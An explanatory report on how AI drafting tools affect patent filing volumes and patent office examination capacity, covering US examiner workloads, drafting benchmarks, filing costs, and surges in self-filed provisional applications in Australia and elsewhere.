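# Machine-generated patent applications and the capacity of patent offices to examine them

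## How does a patent office examine applications, and what limits its capacity?

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Governments grant patents through patent offices. An inventor sends the office a written application, and an examiner, a civil servant trained in the relevant science or engineering, decides whether the invention qualifies. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received about 475,000 new applications in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026).

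Writing a patent application has traditionally been slow, expensive work for an attorney, but AI systems can now do much of it. A machine-written application is one that an AI system drafted entirely or mostly, regardless of who made the invention. A human attorney may write a patent on AI technology without using AI, so the number of such patents is a poor measure of machine drafting. A human examiner still decides each application and has a set number of hours to do it.

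A patent lets its owner exclude others from using an invention, normally for up to 20 years, in exchange for a public description that anyone can read immediately and use freely when the patent ends. According to the USPTO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2024), disclosure helps other people avoid repeating the same research and build on what they read.

A patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, so someone who patents a better lid may still need permission from whoever holds the patent on the cup. When many patents overlap in this way, often with different owners, they form a patent thicket, and a manufacturer must clear or license all of them before selling a product.

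### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose an inventor builds a travel cup whose lid opens by itself once the drink is cool enough to swallow. A bimetal strip moves the lid. The strip is made of two metals that expand at different rates, joined face to face, so it bends as the temperature changes.

Her application has two main parts. The specification describes the cup and explains how to make it. The claims are numbered sentences that define what others may not make, use or sell. Claim 1 might cover a cup with a lid, a vent in the lid, and a bimetal strip that opens the vent when the drink falls below 60°C. Lawyers call this an independent claim because it stands alone. Claim 2 might be a narrower, dependent claim that covers the cup of claim 1 in which the strip is made of steel and copper.

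The inventor can begin with a provisional application, a low-cost first filing that fixes an early date. IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026) explains that this application gets no substantive examination and gives no enforceable protection, but that she can show and sell the cup in the meantime and keep the option of a patent. To keep the benefit of the early date, she must file a standard application within 12 months, which the office can examine and grant (US law calls it non-provisional). An inventor who does all this without a patent attorney is a self-filer. If she also wants protection in Germany and Japan, she must apply there too, and each office makes its own decision. The applications together make up a patent family.

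The US office first checks the standard application's form and fees. A contractor then classifies it by technology so that it can go to an examiner who knows the field, and it joins the queue. The office publishes the text around 18 months after the earliest filing date, whether or not anyone has examined it. Publication usually comes before the examiner's first decision, for which the average US wait was 22.6 months in fiscal 2025. The cup's description can then be cited against other people's later applications, even if the inventor never gets a patent.

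The examiner begins by reading the specification and working out what the claims cover. The examiner then searches for prior art, which is everything made public before the filing date, including older patents, journal articles, catalogues and web pages. Some companies deliberately add to the prior art through defensive publication, which means making an idea public so that nobody can patent it. Offices increasingly give examiners software for the search. In AI-assisted examination, an office uses AI to classify, search or analyse applications, while an examiner makes the decisions.

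Three of the tests that the claims must pass matter most here.

A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier item contains every element of it. Claim 1 would not be novel if an old catalogue showed a cup with a vent and a bimetal strip set to 60°C. It would still be novel over a catalogue cup with a vent that the drinker opens by thumb, because that cup has no strip.

Inventive step (non-obviousness in US law) is harder to judge. Suppose the search finds the thumb-operated cup and a patent on a saucepan with a bimetal strip that opens a steam valve. Neither contains the whole invention, so the examiner has to decide whether a skilled designer of lids who knew both would have found it obvious to put the strip in the cup. The inventor will reply that the saucepan valve opens on heating and hers opens on cooling, and reasonable examiners could disagree about whether her invention is obvious.

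Enablement requires the inventor's own text to teach a skilled person to make and use what it describes. A specification that mentions only "suitable metals" may fail if a competent lid maker would need long experimentation to get the vent to open near 60°C. A claim to any material that changes shape with heat may also fail if the specification teaches only one strip. Fluent writing does not help an application pass this test, and the examiner has to think about whether the invention would work.

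In US practice, the burden of proof is on the patent office. An application is presumed to meet the legal requirements, and an examiner who cannot give a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. If an earlier patent already covers the same invention but the examiner runs out of time before finding it, the applicant's claim is allowed.

The first action is the examiner's first written decision on whether the claims can be allowed. Suppose it rejects claim 1 over the cup and the saucepan. The inventor can argue, or she can amend the claim, for instance by adding that the strip holds the vent shut while the drink is hot. The examiner then allows the claims or issues a final rejection. After a final rejection in the United States, the inventor can appeal, give up, or pay for a request for continued examination (RCE), which gives her another round of examination on the same application. If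 the examiner allows the claims, the inventor pays an issue fee and the office grants the patent.

She may also file a continuation while the first application is pending. This is a later application with the same specification and early date but different claims, perhaps for the lid alone or for a flask. One specification can therefore lead to several patents. Each continuation joins the queue as a new application, unlike an RCE. In fiscal 2025 the office counted 607,897 new applications and RCEs combined. Of these, 475,202 were new applications, and the other 133,000 or so, about 22 percent, were RCEs.

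### Hours and counts

An examiner may not have enough time to examine an application as thoroughly as it requires. The US patent office gives every application an "expectancy", a number of hours that depends on its technology. In October 2025, expectancies ranged from about 19 to about 35 hours, according to the slides for the USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). Those hours have to cover the whole case. Budens (2014), then head of the examiners' union, told Congress that the figure is an average and that examiners generally spend the hours over about two years of back-and-forth with the applicant.

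Seniority changes the figure a great deal. The standard allotment applies to an examiner at grade 12 of the federal pay scale. Everyone else has a factor, from 0.55 at grade 5 to 1.45 at grade 15, and the office expects output to rise with it. Dividing the allotment by the factor gives the hours an examiner really has for one application:

| Examiner's grade | Factor | Field with the shortest allotment | Field with the longest allotment |
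|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | 0.55 | 35 hours | 64 hours |
| 12 (standard) | 1.00 | 19 hours | 35 hours |
| 15 (highest) | 1.45 | 13 hours | 24 hours |

These time allotments change slowly. Older USPTO slides list 27.7 hours for satellite communications and 16.6 for another field. USPTO told the Senate that examiners with the least time began to get more in October 2019.

The office tracks output in "counts". Each application is worth two, and the first action is worth the largest share because most of the reading and searching happens there. Faile's *Examination Time and the Production System* gives an older schedule, in which examiners received 1.25 counts for the first action, 0.25 for a final rejection and none for a second non-final action. Under that schedule, a grade 15 examiner in a 25-hour field has about 11 hours to read the cup application, search the prior art and write the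 first action. An examiner who later finds a better reason to reject gets no credit for reopening the case with another non-final action.

Under the fiscal 2026 rules in the USPTO slides, production makes up 40 percent of an examiner's rating. An examiner must meet 100 percent of the production target to be rated "fully successful" on production, and anything under 90 percent is unacceptable. Examiners can get extra time for unusually long claims or a long specification. Applicants also submit lists of prior art they know about, and an examiner who considers 50 or more of these references gets one additional hour. For exactly 50 references, that is 72 seconds each, although the examiner can ask for more time.

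The number of claims in an application affects the examiner's work as much as its length does. An examiner must compare each independent claim with the prior art separately, according to the USPTO analysis, so six independent claims require six determinations. Each dependent claim adds a smaller amount of work. The office charges extra for each independent claim beyond three and each claim of any kind beyond 20, and in fiscal 2021 about 82 percent of applications stayed within both limits.

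Work done by other offices can reduce some of the examination load. When a foreign office has found the claims in one member of a patent family allowable, the applicant can request faster examination of another member through the Patent Prosecution Highway. The US office now gives examiners 1.5 counts for such a case instead of two, but it receives only about 8,500 of them a year, or 1.8 percent of filings.

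In fiscal 2025, examiners spent about 77 percent of each 80-hour fortnight on examination, or roughly 1,600 hours a year. At that rate, a grade 12 examiner in a 25-hour field can finish about 64 applications a year, and 10,000 extra applications would occupy about 156 such examiners for a year. New recruits start at lower grades. One who starts at grade 7, with a factor of 0.7, produces about half as much as a grade 15 colleague. A supervisor also has to review every action a junior examiner writes, so hiring takes up some experienced staff's time at first and saves time only later.

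### The backlog

The backlog is the stock of applications still waiting for a first action. The USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025) calls it unexamined inventory and leaves RCEs out of it. Apart from the few applicants who withdraw before anyone looks at their case, it obeys simple arithmetic:

change in backlog = new applications − first actions

In April 2026, the US patent office announced that it was issuing more first actions than it received new applications within a fiscal year for the first time in nearly ten years, and that its backlog had fallen to about 777,000 applications (USPTO, 2026).

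Pendency, the time an application waits, depends on the backlog. At the end of fiscal 2025 the backlog was 788,000 applications, and about 39,600 new ones were arriving each month. If first actions keep pace with arrivals, a new application waits about 20 months (788,000 ÷ 39,600), close to the office's own forecast of 20.2 months for average first action pendency in fiscal 2026. If new applications rose by 10 percent while output stayed flat, the backlog would grow by about 47,500 in a year, adding 1.2 months to the wait for each year the gap persisted.

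The formula leaves out provisional applications because nobody examines them. Handling one cost the office $142 in fiscal 2022, so a surge of provisionals is mainly a warning of later work. The formula also leaves out RCEs, appeals and replies to rejections, although they draw on the same pool of hours as first actions. An office can therefore shrink its backlog by shifting examiners' hours to first actions while older cases wait longer for a final decision. The other common measure, pendency to the final decision, includes that delay. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found signs of this pattern in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*. By August 2026 the backlog was down to about 756,000, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent since January 2025.

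Patent offices have to plan their capacity years ahead, using forecasts based on past data. According to *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the USPTO predicts new applications largely from growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), with allowance for foreign activity, law and applicants' behaviour. It then compares the expected workload with current capacity to work out how many people it needs. In its 2026 budget, the office projects that new applications will grow by 2.0 percent every year to 2031. A sudden fall in the price of drafting would not show up in GDP, so forecasters would have to detect it some other way.

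### Who pays for examination

In *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, Kappos (2026) stressed to a House subcommittee that the US patent office receives no net appropriation from taxpayers and that every dollar it spends comes from its users. Kappos ran the office from 2009 to 2013 and saw the effects of this dependence on fees. When fee income fell in the 2009 downturn, the office froze hiring, suspended training and cut overtime. By May 2010, it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine. The office now keeps a reserve to soften such shocks, with a target of about three months' spending.

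More applications bring a fee-funded office more money, but its capacity may not grow with its workload because the fees it collects up front don't cover the cost of examination. Under the schedule that took effect in January 2025, a large company pays $2,000 for filing, search and examination together. The USPTO analysis puts the average cost of those steps at $5,780 in fiscal 2022, so the gap is probably wider now. Small entities get 60 percent off most fees and pay $730 if they file electronically. Micro entities, which must meet an income limit and have few earlier applications, get 80 percent off and pay $400, about 7 percent of the average cost.

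The office deliberately keeps these fees low because inventors know little at first about what their ideas are worth, and charging the full cost would deter some of them from applying. It recovers the money later through maintenance fees, which owners pay to keep their patents in force. A large company pays $2,150 after three and a half years, $4,040 after seven and a half, and $8,280 after eleven and a half. By the time these fees are due, the owner knows whether the invention sells. Maintenance fees bring in about half of all US patent fee income and subsidise the examination of new applications.

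This works as long as enough applications become patents that their owners want to keep. A large company that gets a patent without an RCE and maintains it to the end pays $17,760, several times the cost of the examination. A micro entity that does the same pays $3,552, which is less than the examination cost. If an applicant of any size abandons the case after the first action, the office has already done most of the work and collects no later fees to pay for it. A surge in applications with little commercial value would therefore raise the office's costs immediately, while bringing in only a fraction of the money needed to examine them and few of the maintenance fees that normally make up the difference.

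## How well can AI write a patent application, and what does it cost?

Drafting one patent application takes attorneys and technical experts 30 to 40 hours and costs $5,000 to $15,000. *PatentScore* (Yoo, Xu and Cao, 2025) reports these figures and attributes them to the World Intellectual Property Organization. AI systems can now produce a complete draft, with claims and drawings, in under an hour. An experienced attorney can turn such a draft into a sound application, but using one is much riskier for someone who cannot tell what is missing from it.

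### From notes to a finished draft

The inventor of the self-opening cup lid might start with a page of notes, a sketch and some temperature readings. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, describe a system built at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories that would turn this material into an application in roughly seven steps:

1. The system reads everything the inventor supplies and pulls out the technical facts.
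2. It sorts those facts under four headings: problem, insight, solution and effect. Here the problem is scalded mouths, the insight is that a bimetal strip bends at a predictable temperature, the solution is a strip that opens a vent below 60°C, and the effect is that nobody can drink too early.
3. It decides what to protect. It looks for earlier products that might defeat a broad claim, and for ways a competitor could avoid a narrow one, such as replacing the strip with a plug of wax.
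4. It writes the claims, starting with broad independent claims and then adding narrower dependent ones.
5. It writes a specification that supports each claim, and adds alternative versions of the invention, which patent lawyers call embodiments.
6. It generates drawings with numbered parts and checks that the numbers and terms match the text.
7. A separate AI system scores the draft and lists its weaknesses, and the drafting system revises it.

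The dependent claims from step 4 serve as fallbacks. If the examiner finds an old cup with a vent that opens by itself, the broad claim fails, but a dependent claim to a strip that also holds the vent shut while the drink is hot may survive. Koike-Akino and colleagues instructed every model they tested to write three independent claims and 17 dependent ones, the most the US office allows without extra fees.

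A finished patent is much longer than the notes an inventor might send to an attorney. Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures*, used a language model to rewrite 9,433 granted patents as plain notes of this kind. The patents averaged about 11,200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the notes about 1,200. The notes kept the core technical content, so much of the difference was legal structure and repetition.

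Jiang and colleagues also built their own drafting system. One AI agent organises the notes, others write the claims and the specification, and a final agent makes the terms consistent without adding technical content. The system uses models that a law firm can run on its own computers, because inventors often cannot send unpublished ideas to an outside company. It performed better than every open-source model in their comparison and came close to the large commercial ones.

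### Drafting, widening and inventing

People use these systems for three jobs. An inventor may have a complete invention and want the machine to describe it. She may have one version of an invention and want the machine to generate others. Or she may have only a goal, such as making a cup that never burns anyone, and want the machine to suggest ways to achieve it.

Widening an invention is easy to automate. The Mitsubishi system can split one piece of research into several inventions, then look for the causes of the underlying problem and ways to extend the solution. It also varies the components, the order of the steps and the division of work between hardware and software. Suppose it finds three ways to move the cup's vent (a bimetal strip, a wax plug and a spring that changes shape with heat), four vessels (a cup, a flask, a baby bottle and a soup jar) and three kinds of claim (to the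 object, a way of making it and a way of using it). That gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 claim sets from one idea. An examiner might reject many of them as obvious once one is known, but would still have to read them.

The line between these jobs matters because a patent needs a human inventor, but the line is easy to cross. The standard instruction in the Mitsubishi tests included a request for extra embodiments as part of an ordinary draft. In a sample report on one draft, the AI reviewer warned against filing it unchanged, partly because it doubted that the inventors had possessed everything in the draft. It flagged two features as having originated in the drafting. The law firm Steptoe points out in *AI Can Draft Your Patent. It Can't Sign It* that the official file need not disclose that AI drafted an application, so later readers may have no record of where a particular embodiment came from.

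When AI proposes the whole invention, the text may be convincing without any real work behind it. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of whether AI tools can write specifications plausible enough that an examiner is unlikely to reject them for inadequate disclosure. It argues that requiring human review of AI drafts will not be enough to deal with the problem.

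### What the 2025 tests measured

Most tests from 2025 covered only part of an attorney's job, and the models named in them are now at least a year and a half old.

Shomee, Maity and Medya (2025), in *PATENTWRITER*, gave six models the first claim of a patent and asked them to write the abstract, the short summary on the front page. They used about 1,000 US patents from each of 21 technical fields. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, a small DeepSeek model, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model scored between 0.85 and 0.89 against the original abstracts on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models can draft an application, because an abstract mostly restates the claim. The measure also probably rewards text that stays close to the original wording, since Llama 2, one of the oldest models in the test, scored higher than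 GPT-4.1 in all three groups of fields.

Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write the first claim for 400 patents, then used the same model to score the claims on seven points, including punctuation, structure and ambiguous scope. Its scores correlated strongly with those of human experts (r = 0.819, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation is a test of the automatic scoring and provides little information about the quality of the claims.

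*Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of patent law with the preliminary paper of the examination for European patent attorneys. The models judged 480 legal statements true or false. OpenAI's o1 got 82 percent right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75 percent and GPT-4o 70 percent, while the smallest Llama model did no better than guessing. None reached the 90 percent that the researchers set as the professional standard. The version of o1 they tested dates from September 2024, and OpenAI has released several generations of stronger models since, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model would score. The true-or-false questions also didn't test drafting.

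Chai, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications*, came closer to the real task. They took 80 human-written patent documents published before ChatGPT appeared, gave the claims, abstracts, technical descriptions and drawings to two commercial drafting tools, Eureka and MindFlowing, and had the tools write new specifications, 40 each. They then compared the average number of defects in a document:

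| Type of defect | Human | Eureka | MindFlowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of formal rules | 2.70 | 4.40 | 3.78 |
| High-risk technical defect | 0.33 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Medium-risk technical defect | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.28 |
| Low-risk technical defect | 1.91 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Mismatch between text and drawings | 0.14 | 1.21 | 3.41 |
| Total | 7.13 | 9.04 | 12.14 |

The human documents had more typing errors and other small slips, but the machine drafts had over five times as many high-risk defects, such as invented technical details and contradictions with the claims. The machine drafts also contained unsupported promises of benefits and references to the wrong parts of drawings. Some of the high-risk defects were easy to fix. In the section that states the technical field, for example, many came from confusing a full patent with a utility model, a separate kind of patent document.

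The comparison somewhat favored the human texts, because they were finished publications and the AI texts were nearly raw output. The researchers also have a conflict of interest, since they work for Patsnap, which makes Eureka, the better of the two tools. They do not name the language models inside either product, so it is unclear exactly how far newer models have surpassed them. Poor handling of drawings is the weakness most likely to have shrunk since, because MindFlowing produced no figures and newer systems generate text and drawings together.

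### Newer models and blind comparisons

Koike-Akino and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.6 and its two predecessors write complete applications. They collected more than 100 drafts based on ten scientific reports, and an AI judge scored each one from 1 to 10 on its claims, disclosure, figures, resistance to rejection and readiness to file. The fastest setting of GPT-5.6 averaged 5.53 and took about five minutes. A slower setting that reasoned for about 12 minutes scored 6.58, and an agent that took about 42 minutes scored 6.80. A specialised patent agent scored 7.02, but it was tested on only two inventions. Most of the AI set-ups scored higher than a skilled human drafter with hundreds of filings. On the judge's scale, a draft that scores 7 still needs meaningful revisions before filing.

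Feedback from the judge could partly replace a more expensive model. After several rounds of feedback and revision, scores for drafts from the fastest setting rose from 5.43 to 6.71, about what the slower setting scored when it revised without that feedback.

These scores need some discounting. On the 22 drafts that a patent attorney also marked, the AI judge's scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's overall and 3.41 points higher on disclosure, which covers enablement. The two broadly agreed about which drafts had better figures (r = 0.83), but hardly agreed about which had stronger claims (r = 0.10) or would best withstand an examiner's objections (r = 0.04). The comparison relies on only one attorney, who may have marked harshly.

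The low agreement on claims probably differs from the high correlation that Yoo and colleagues found because the two tests measured different things. An automatic marker can check a claim's structure and punctuation, but it is much harder to judge whether the claim is broad enough to stop a competitor and narrow enough to survive the prior art. Across the GPT set-ups, longer thinking was associated with better disclosure and figures but had almost no relationship with claim strength (r = 0.02). *When Reasoning Hurts Legal Drafting* (2026), another study in which licensed patent attorneys scored machine-written claims, reports that reasoning can even make claims worse.

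The best-designed experiment so far tested lawyers working with AI, which is how most law firms would use it. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms and randomly gave 90 of them a Google writing tool. The other 43 worked without generative AI. Each lawyer received notes and drawings for a made-up invention and had to write five to seven dependent claims and a short description. Attorneys from a separate firm scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that the AI group's drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after about ten days and 0.38 higher after about 90. A gain of 0.34 would move a draft from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile.

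The improvement is useful but modest. The drafts were short excerpts, and for part of the trial the tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with stronger models. Google also paid for the study, and the participating firms do patent work for Google.

Some company lawyers describe much larger gains. At a conference in October 2026, current and former in-house counsel from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judge AI-drafted patents better than human-written ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. These lawyers see many applications, and their claim fits the direction of the other evidence. But Law360's public summary omits the number of drafts and judges, the scoring criteria, which models wrote the drafts, and whether a human edited them first. "Often" could mean 30 percent of the time or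 70. The result would also depend on who wrote the human drafts, since companies that file in bulk may pay for fast, routine work. Berkeley Policy Institute's *Project on Quality Assessment for AI-based Patent Drafting* notes that no shared framework for judging patent quality is ready to apply to AI-drafted applications.

### Which failures come from the model, and which from the user?

Mark Summerfield, who writes about Australian patents, is far more pessimistic in *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated 'Slopplications'?* (Patentology, 2025). Summerfield accepts that an experienced professional can use AI to speed up good work. Summerfield's objections concern people who file without an attorney, whose filings in Australia rose sharply in 2025.

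One objection is that machine drafts don't explain how to make the invention. If the cup inventor says only that the vent opens when the drink is cool, a model may write several fluent pages without explaining how thick the strip should be or how to fix it to the lid. Summerfield thinks AI typically cannot fill such gaps for a truly new invention, because little in its training data resembles the invention.

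Another problem is that the claims stay too close to the prompt. If the inventor mentions a strip of steel and copper, the model may put steel and copper into claim 1, and a competitor can freely sell an otherwise identical cup that uses steel and brass. A machine draft may also lack good fallback claims, because it does not account for what an examiner might find.

The most serious objection is that the applicant usually cannot repair these gaps. An applicant who adds new technical information after filing loses the original filing date for that information. Suppose the examiner asks eight months later how the strip works. The inventor may know the answer, but she cannot add it to the application without refiling with a later date, and by then a competitor may have published something similar.

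When AI-written claims copy the prompt, the main problem seems to be the instructions. Koike-Akino and colleagues told their models to plan a claim strategy and generate alternatives, and their systems produced broad claims with layers of fallbacks. Someone who types "write a patent for my cup" into a chatbot doesn't know to ask for this, but a specialised tool can include those instructions, so the user's ignorance matters less as tools improve. The models themselves are still limited. They can generate broader claims, but the weak agreement between the AI judge and the attorney suggests that they cannot yet reliably identify which of those claims are worth having.

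Thin enablement is harder to assign to one side. Only the inventor knows which strips she tried and which failed, and no model can recover that from a vague note. A good attorney would ask her. An AI system could ask too, and the Mitsubishi system's analysis does list missing facts, but none of these benchmarks tested how well a machine interviews an inventor. Koike-Akino and colleagues started from full scientific reports. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the notes contained enough information and treated getting missing facts from the inventor as a separate problem. Summerfield's objection about enablement therefore applies to the situation that the tests leave out. A model that doesn't ask may also invent the missing detail, and an inexperienced user may not notice.

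The rule against adding material later applies whether or not AI wrote the draft, and it makes the reviewer's judgement crucial. The Google-funded trial had less encouraging results on reviewers' judgement. After three months, the lawyers had to correct a faulty machine-written draft without AI help. Senior lawyers who had been using the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not. Among lawyers with under seven years' experience, Autor and colleagues found no average improvement, and the results were more spread out in both directions. Only 24 junior lawyers completed this task, seven of them in the control group, so the finding for juniors is tentative. But if trained junior lawyers don't reliably learn to spot errors by working with AI, an inventor filing for the first time is unlikely to do better.

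Summerfield also warns that describing an invention to a free chatbot might count as a non-confidential disclosure, because these services often reserve the right to train on what people type. The invention could then lose its novelty, which would ruin the application before anyone drafts it.

### The cost of 1 application and of 100

The table compares what a large company would pay to file a US patent application drafted by an attorney, drafted by AI and reviewed by an attorney for five hours, or drafted by AI without review. In each case, the company pays the standard $2,000 in official fees up front. The comparison assumes that attorney drafting costs $10,000, the middle of the range that Yoo and colleagues give, or about $286 an hour over 35 hours. It also assumes that AI drafting costs $20 in computing per application.

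| Who drafts | Drafting and review | Official fees | Total for 1 | Total for 100 | Fees as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | $1,200,000 | 17% |
| AI, with 5 hours of attorney review | $1,450 | $2,000 | $3,450 | $345,000 | 58% |
| AI, with no review | $20 | $2,000 | $2,020 | $202,000 | 99% |

The $20 per draft is a guess, but the result hardly depends on it. At $200 per draft, official fees would still make up 91 percent of the cost of an unreviewed application. The length of the review matters much more, because official fees are the largest cost only if the attorney spends less than about seven hours on each application.

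For a small company the change is even larger, because its official fees are only $730. Filing 100 applications would cost it about $1,073,000 with an attorney and about $75,000 with unreviewed AI drafts. Micro-entity fees are even lower, but an applicant filing 100 applications would soon have too many earlier ones to qualify. Provisional applications can cost less still. Summerfield gives the Australian fee for filing one as A$100, so 100 would cost A$10,000 plus the computing.

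The table probably overstates what an attorney would charge for 100 variants of one cup, since much of the text would be the same. It also leaves out maintenance fees, which are due years after filing, and the cost of answering the examiner. The attorney's bill used to be the main expense for a company deciding whether to file.

AI saves the most time in mass filing for applicants who don't check what they file. At the speeds that Koike-Akino and colleagues measured, a model could write 100 drafts one after another in 8 to 70 hours, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 hours of professional work. *AI vs Patent Attorney*, from IAA-Vic, a local inventors' association, describes an Australian inventor who used AI to draft an application for a motorised bird feeder. That one application took more than 20 hours of work and 63 pages of conversation logs. Repeating this effort 100 times would take a full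 working year.

Before examination began, a large company that hired an attorney used to spend about twice what the US patent office spends on an average examination. A large company that files an unreviewed AI draft spends about a third of what the office spends, and a small company that does the same spends about an eighth.

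## Has AI increased the number of patent applications?

Cheap first filings have risen sharply in Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, and AI is very probably the main reason. Applications that examiners must read have barely increased so far, except in Japan, where an extraordinary number arrived in a single month.

### The jump in Australian provisionals

Australia has the clearest data because its records show who filed each provisional application, even though the text stays secret. IP Australia received 4,343 provisionals in 2024 and 6,867 in 2025, an increase of 58.1 percent. Standard applications fell by 0.4 percent to 30,327, according to Mark Summerfield's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (Patentology, 2026).

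The office has handled this many provisional applications before. The 2025 total was the highest since 2008 but still more than 6 percent below the 2005 total, according to Mondaq's *IP Australia 2026 Intellectual Property Report* (2026). Provisional filings had been declining for a decade.

The bigger change is in who files. Self-filers made up 19 percent of provisional applicants in 2021, 27 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. First-time applicants rose from around 42 percent in the previous four years to 63 percent in 2025. If self-filers' share of applications is about the same as their share of applicants, they filed roughly 1,170 provisionals in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. That increase of about 2,400 would account for nearly all of the national increase of 2,524.

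Summerfield's own count for Patentology was similar. From January to October 2025, self-filers submitted 2,563 provisionals, up from 993 in the same months of 2024. Attorneys submitted 2,416, down slightly from 2,456. Summerfield checked the records back to 1995 and found no other year in which self-filers had submitted more than attorneys.

Most of the growth came from 1,121 individuals and 349 companies that had not appeared on any application since 2010, and they averaged about one and a half provisionals each. The five busiest self-filers in those ten months together submitted 139 provisionals, about 5 percent of the self-filed total. The companies tended to stick to one subject, such as nutrition products or the "digital afterlife", while the busiest individuals filed in AI, quantum technology, digital security and energy, sometimes combining several of these in one invention.

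Then, in December, a newly registered company called Nuwey Pty Ltd filed 158 provisionals in under three weeks, about eight a day, all naming the same human inventor. The busiest applicant with an attorney, the University of New South Wales's commercial arm, filed 60 in the whole year. At the traditional 30 to 40 hours each, 158 drafts would have taken one person more than two years. The inventor could have saved up ideas before registering the company, but it is hard to see who would have written all that text without a machine. Villasenor (2024), writing on generative AI and patents the year before the surge, had discussed the incentive to file many provisionals at once. Without Nuwey's filings, the national increase would still have been about 54 percent.

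### Did AI cause the increase?

IP Australia says only that the growth in individual applicants is "consistent with" lower entry costs and faster drafting and searching through digital tools, including AI. Summerfield can think of no other plausible explanation.

The best evidence for Summerfield's view is that the number of applications filed by attorneys did not change. If a stronger economy or more inventiveness had caused the rise in 2025, attorneys' filings should have risen too. The cause mostly affected people who write their own applications. AI changed their situation more than anyone else's, because someone who would never have paid an attorney thousands of dollars could now get a professional-looking document for almost nothing.

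Provisional applications also surged outside Australia. New Zealand's rose from 416 to 745, or 79 percent, while its standard applications fell by 4.4 percent. In South Africa, people without attorneys used to file 40 to 50 provisionals a month. *The Rise Of The DIY Patent* (Davies, 2026) reports that they filed 153 in September 2025 and a record 205 in January 2026. A change to Australian fees or rules could not have caused the South African surge. Davies works for a law firm that would like these inventors as clients, which might bias the firm's warnings about self-filing, but the monthly figures are simple counts.

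The timing fits the AI explanation less well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Australian self-filings stayed flat for the next two years. The count for January to October 2024 was only 6 percent above the 2020–2024 average. Early chatbots may have been too poor at writing long technical documents, or most people may have needed a couple of years to think of using one for a patent. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either.

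Other explanations do worse:

- **A fee cut.** A self-filed provisional costs from around A$110, according to IP Australia. The fee was already so low that a discount could hardly have tripled demand.
- **The end of the innovation patent.** Australia used to offer this cheaper, shorter right, and self-filers liked it. But the country closed it to new applicants in 2021, so any switch to provisionals should have shown up well before 2025.
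- **More things to patent.** This one is harder to dismiss. AI coding tools let people build an app in a weekend, and some of them will want to protect it. Davies found that mobile apps and digital platforms dominate South African self-filings. AI would still be behind the increase, but cheaper drafting would be only part of the story.

AI may also be suggesting the inventions themselves. Summerfield raises this possibility but cannot check it from a list of names and titles.

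Direct evidence would have to come from the text of the applications, which outsiders cannot read. IP Australia's *Provisional patent applications* explains that the office publishes a provisional's title and the applicant's name but no technical details. Titles offer a few hints. Davies quotes a South African title that begins "System and Method for Objective-Constrained Multi-Channel Message Generation with Compliance Gating". It sounds like chatbot output, but human patent attorneys have written similar titles for decades.

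The case for AI as the main cause of the increase is strong but circumstantial. It is still unknown how much of the increase comes from easier drafting and how much from AI helping people to invent or build things.

### Filings in other countries

In Korea, the evidence consists of reports from patent attorneys. Jeon Jong-hak, president of the Korea Patent Attorneys Association, said in September 2026 that many more individuals were using AI platforms to write and file their own applications. The association had surveyed such filings and found serious quality problems in specifications that no attorney had reviewed. The Korean newspaper interview *AI發 '부실특허' 한일 공동대응… IP 공시 활성화 등 협력* (Seo, 2026) gives no numbers for the increase or the quality problems.

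The Korean and Japanese attorneys' associations were worried enough to agree on a joint working group, their first since they began annual exchanges in 1981. Both described mass AI filing and falling quality as their most urgent problem. They fear that a flood of poor applications will delay the examination of good ones, and that inventors will get patents that fail when they try to enforce them. Kitamura Shuichiro, the Japanese association's president, said that people sorting applications one at a time could not keep up if AI produced large numbers in an instant. The Korean association is also writing guidelines on AI use, drawing on earlier Japanese ones. Attorneys have a reason to stress the dangers, because they lose business when inventors draft their own applications. But they are also among the few people who see the bad drafts, because self-filers come to them for help.

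Japan's official total of patent applications rose 17 percent from 2024 to 2025, which Mondaq (2026) attributes to a surge of more than 82,000 in December. Japan normally receives about 300,000 applications a year, or 25,000 a month, so the extra filings in December could account for the whole annual increase. One or a few very large filers could produce such a spike, but thousands of inventors gradually taking up AI would not. Summerfield had already noted reports that the technology group SoftBank was filing about five times as many applications as second-placed Canon, probably with help from AI.

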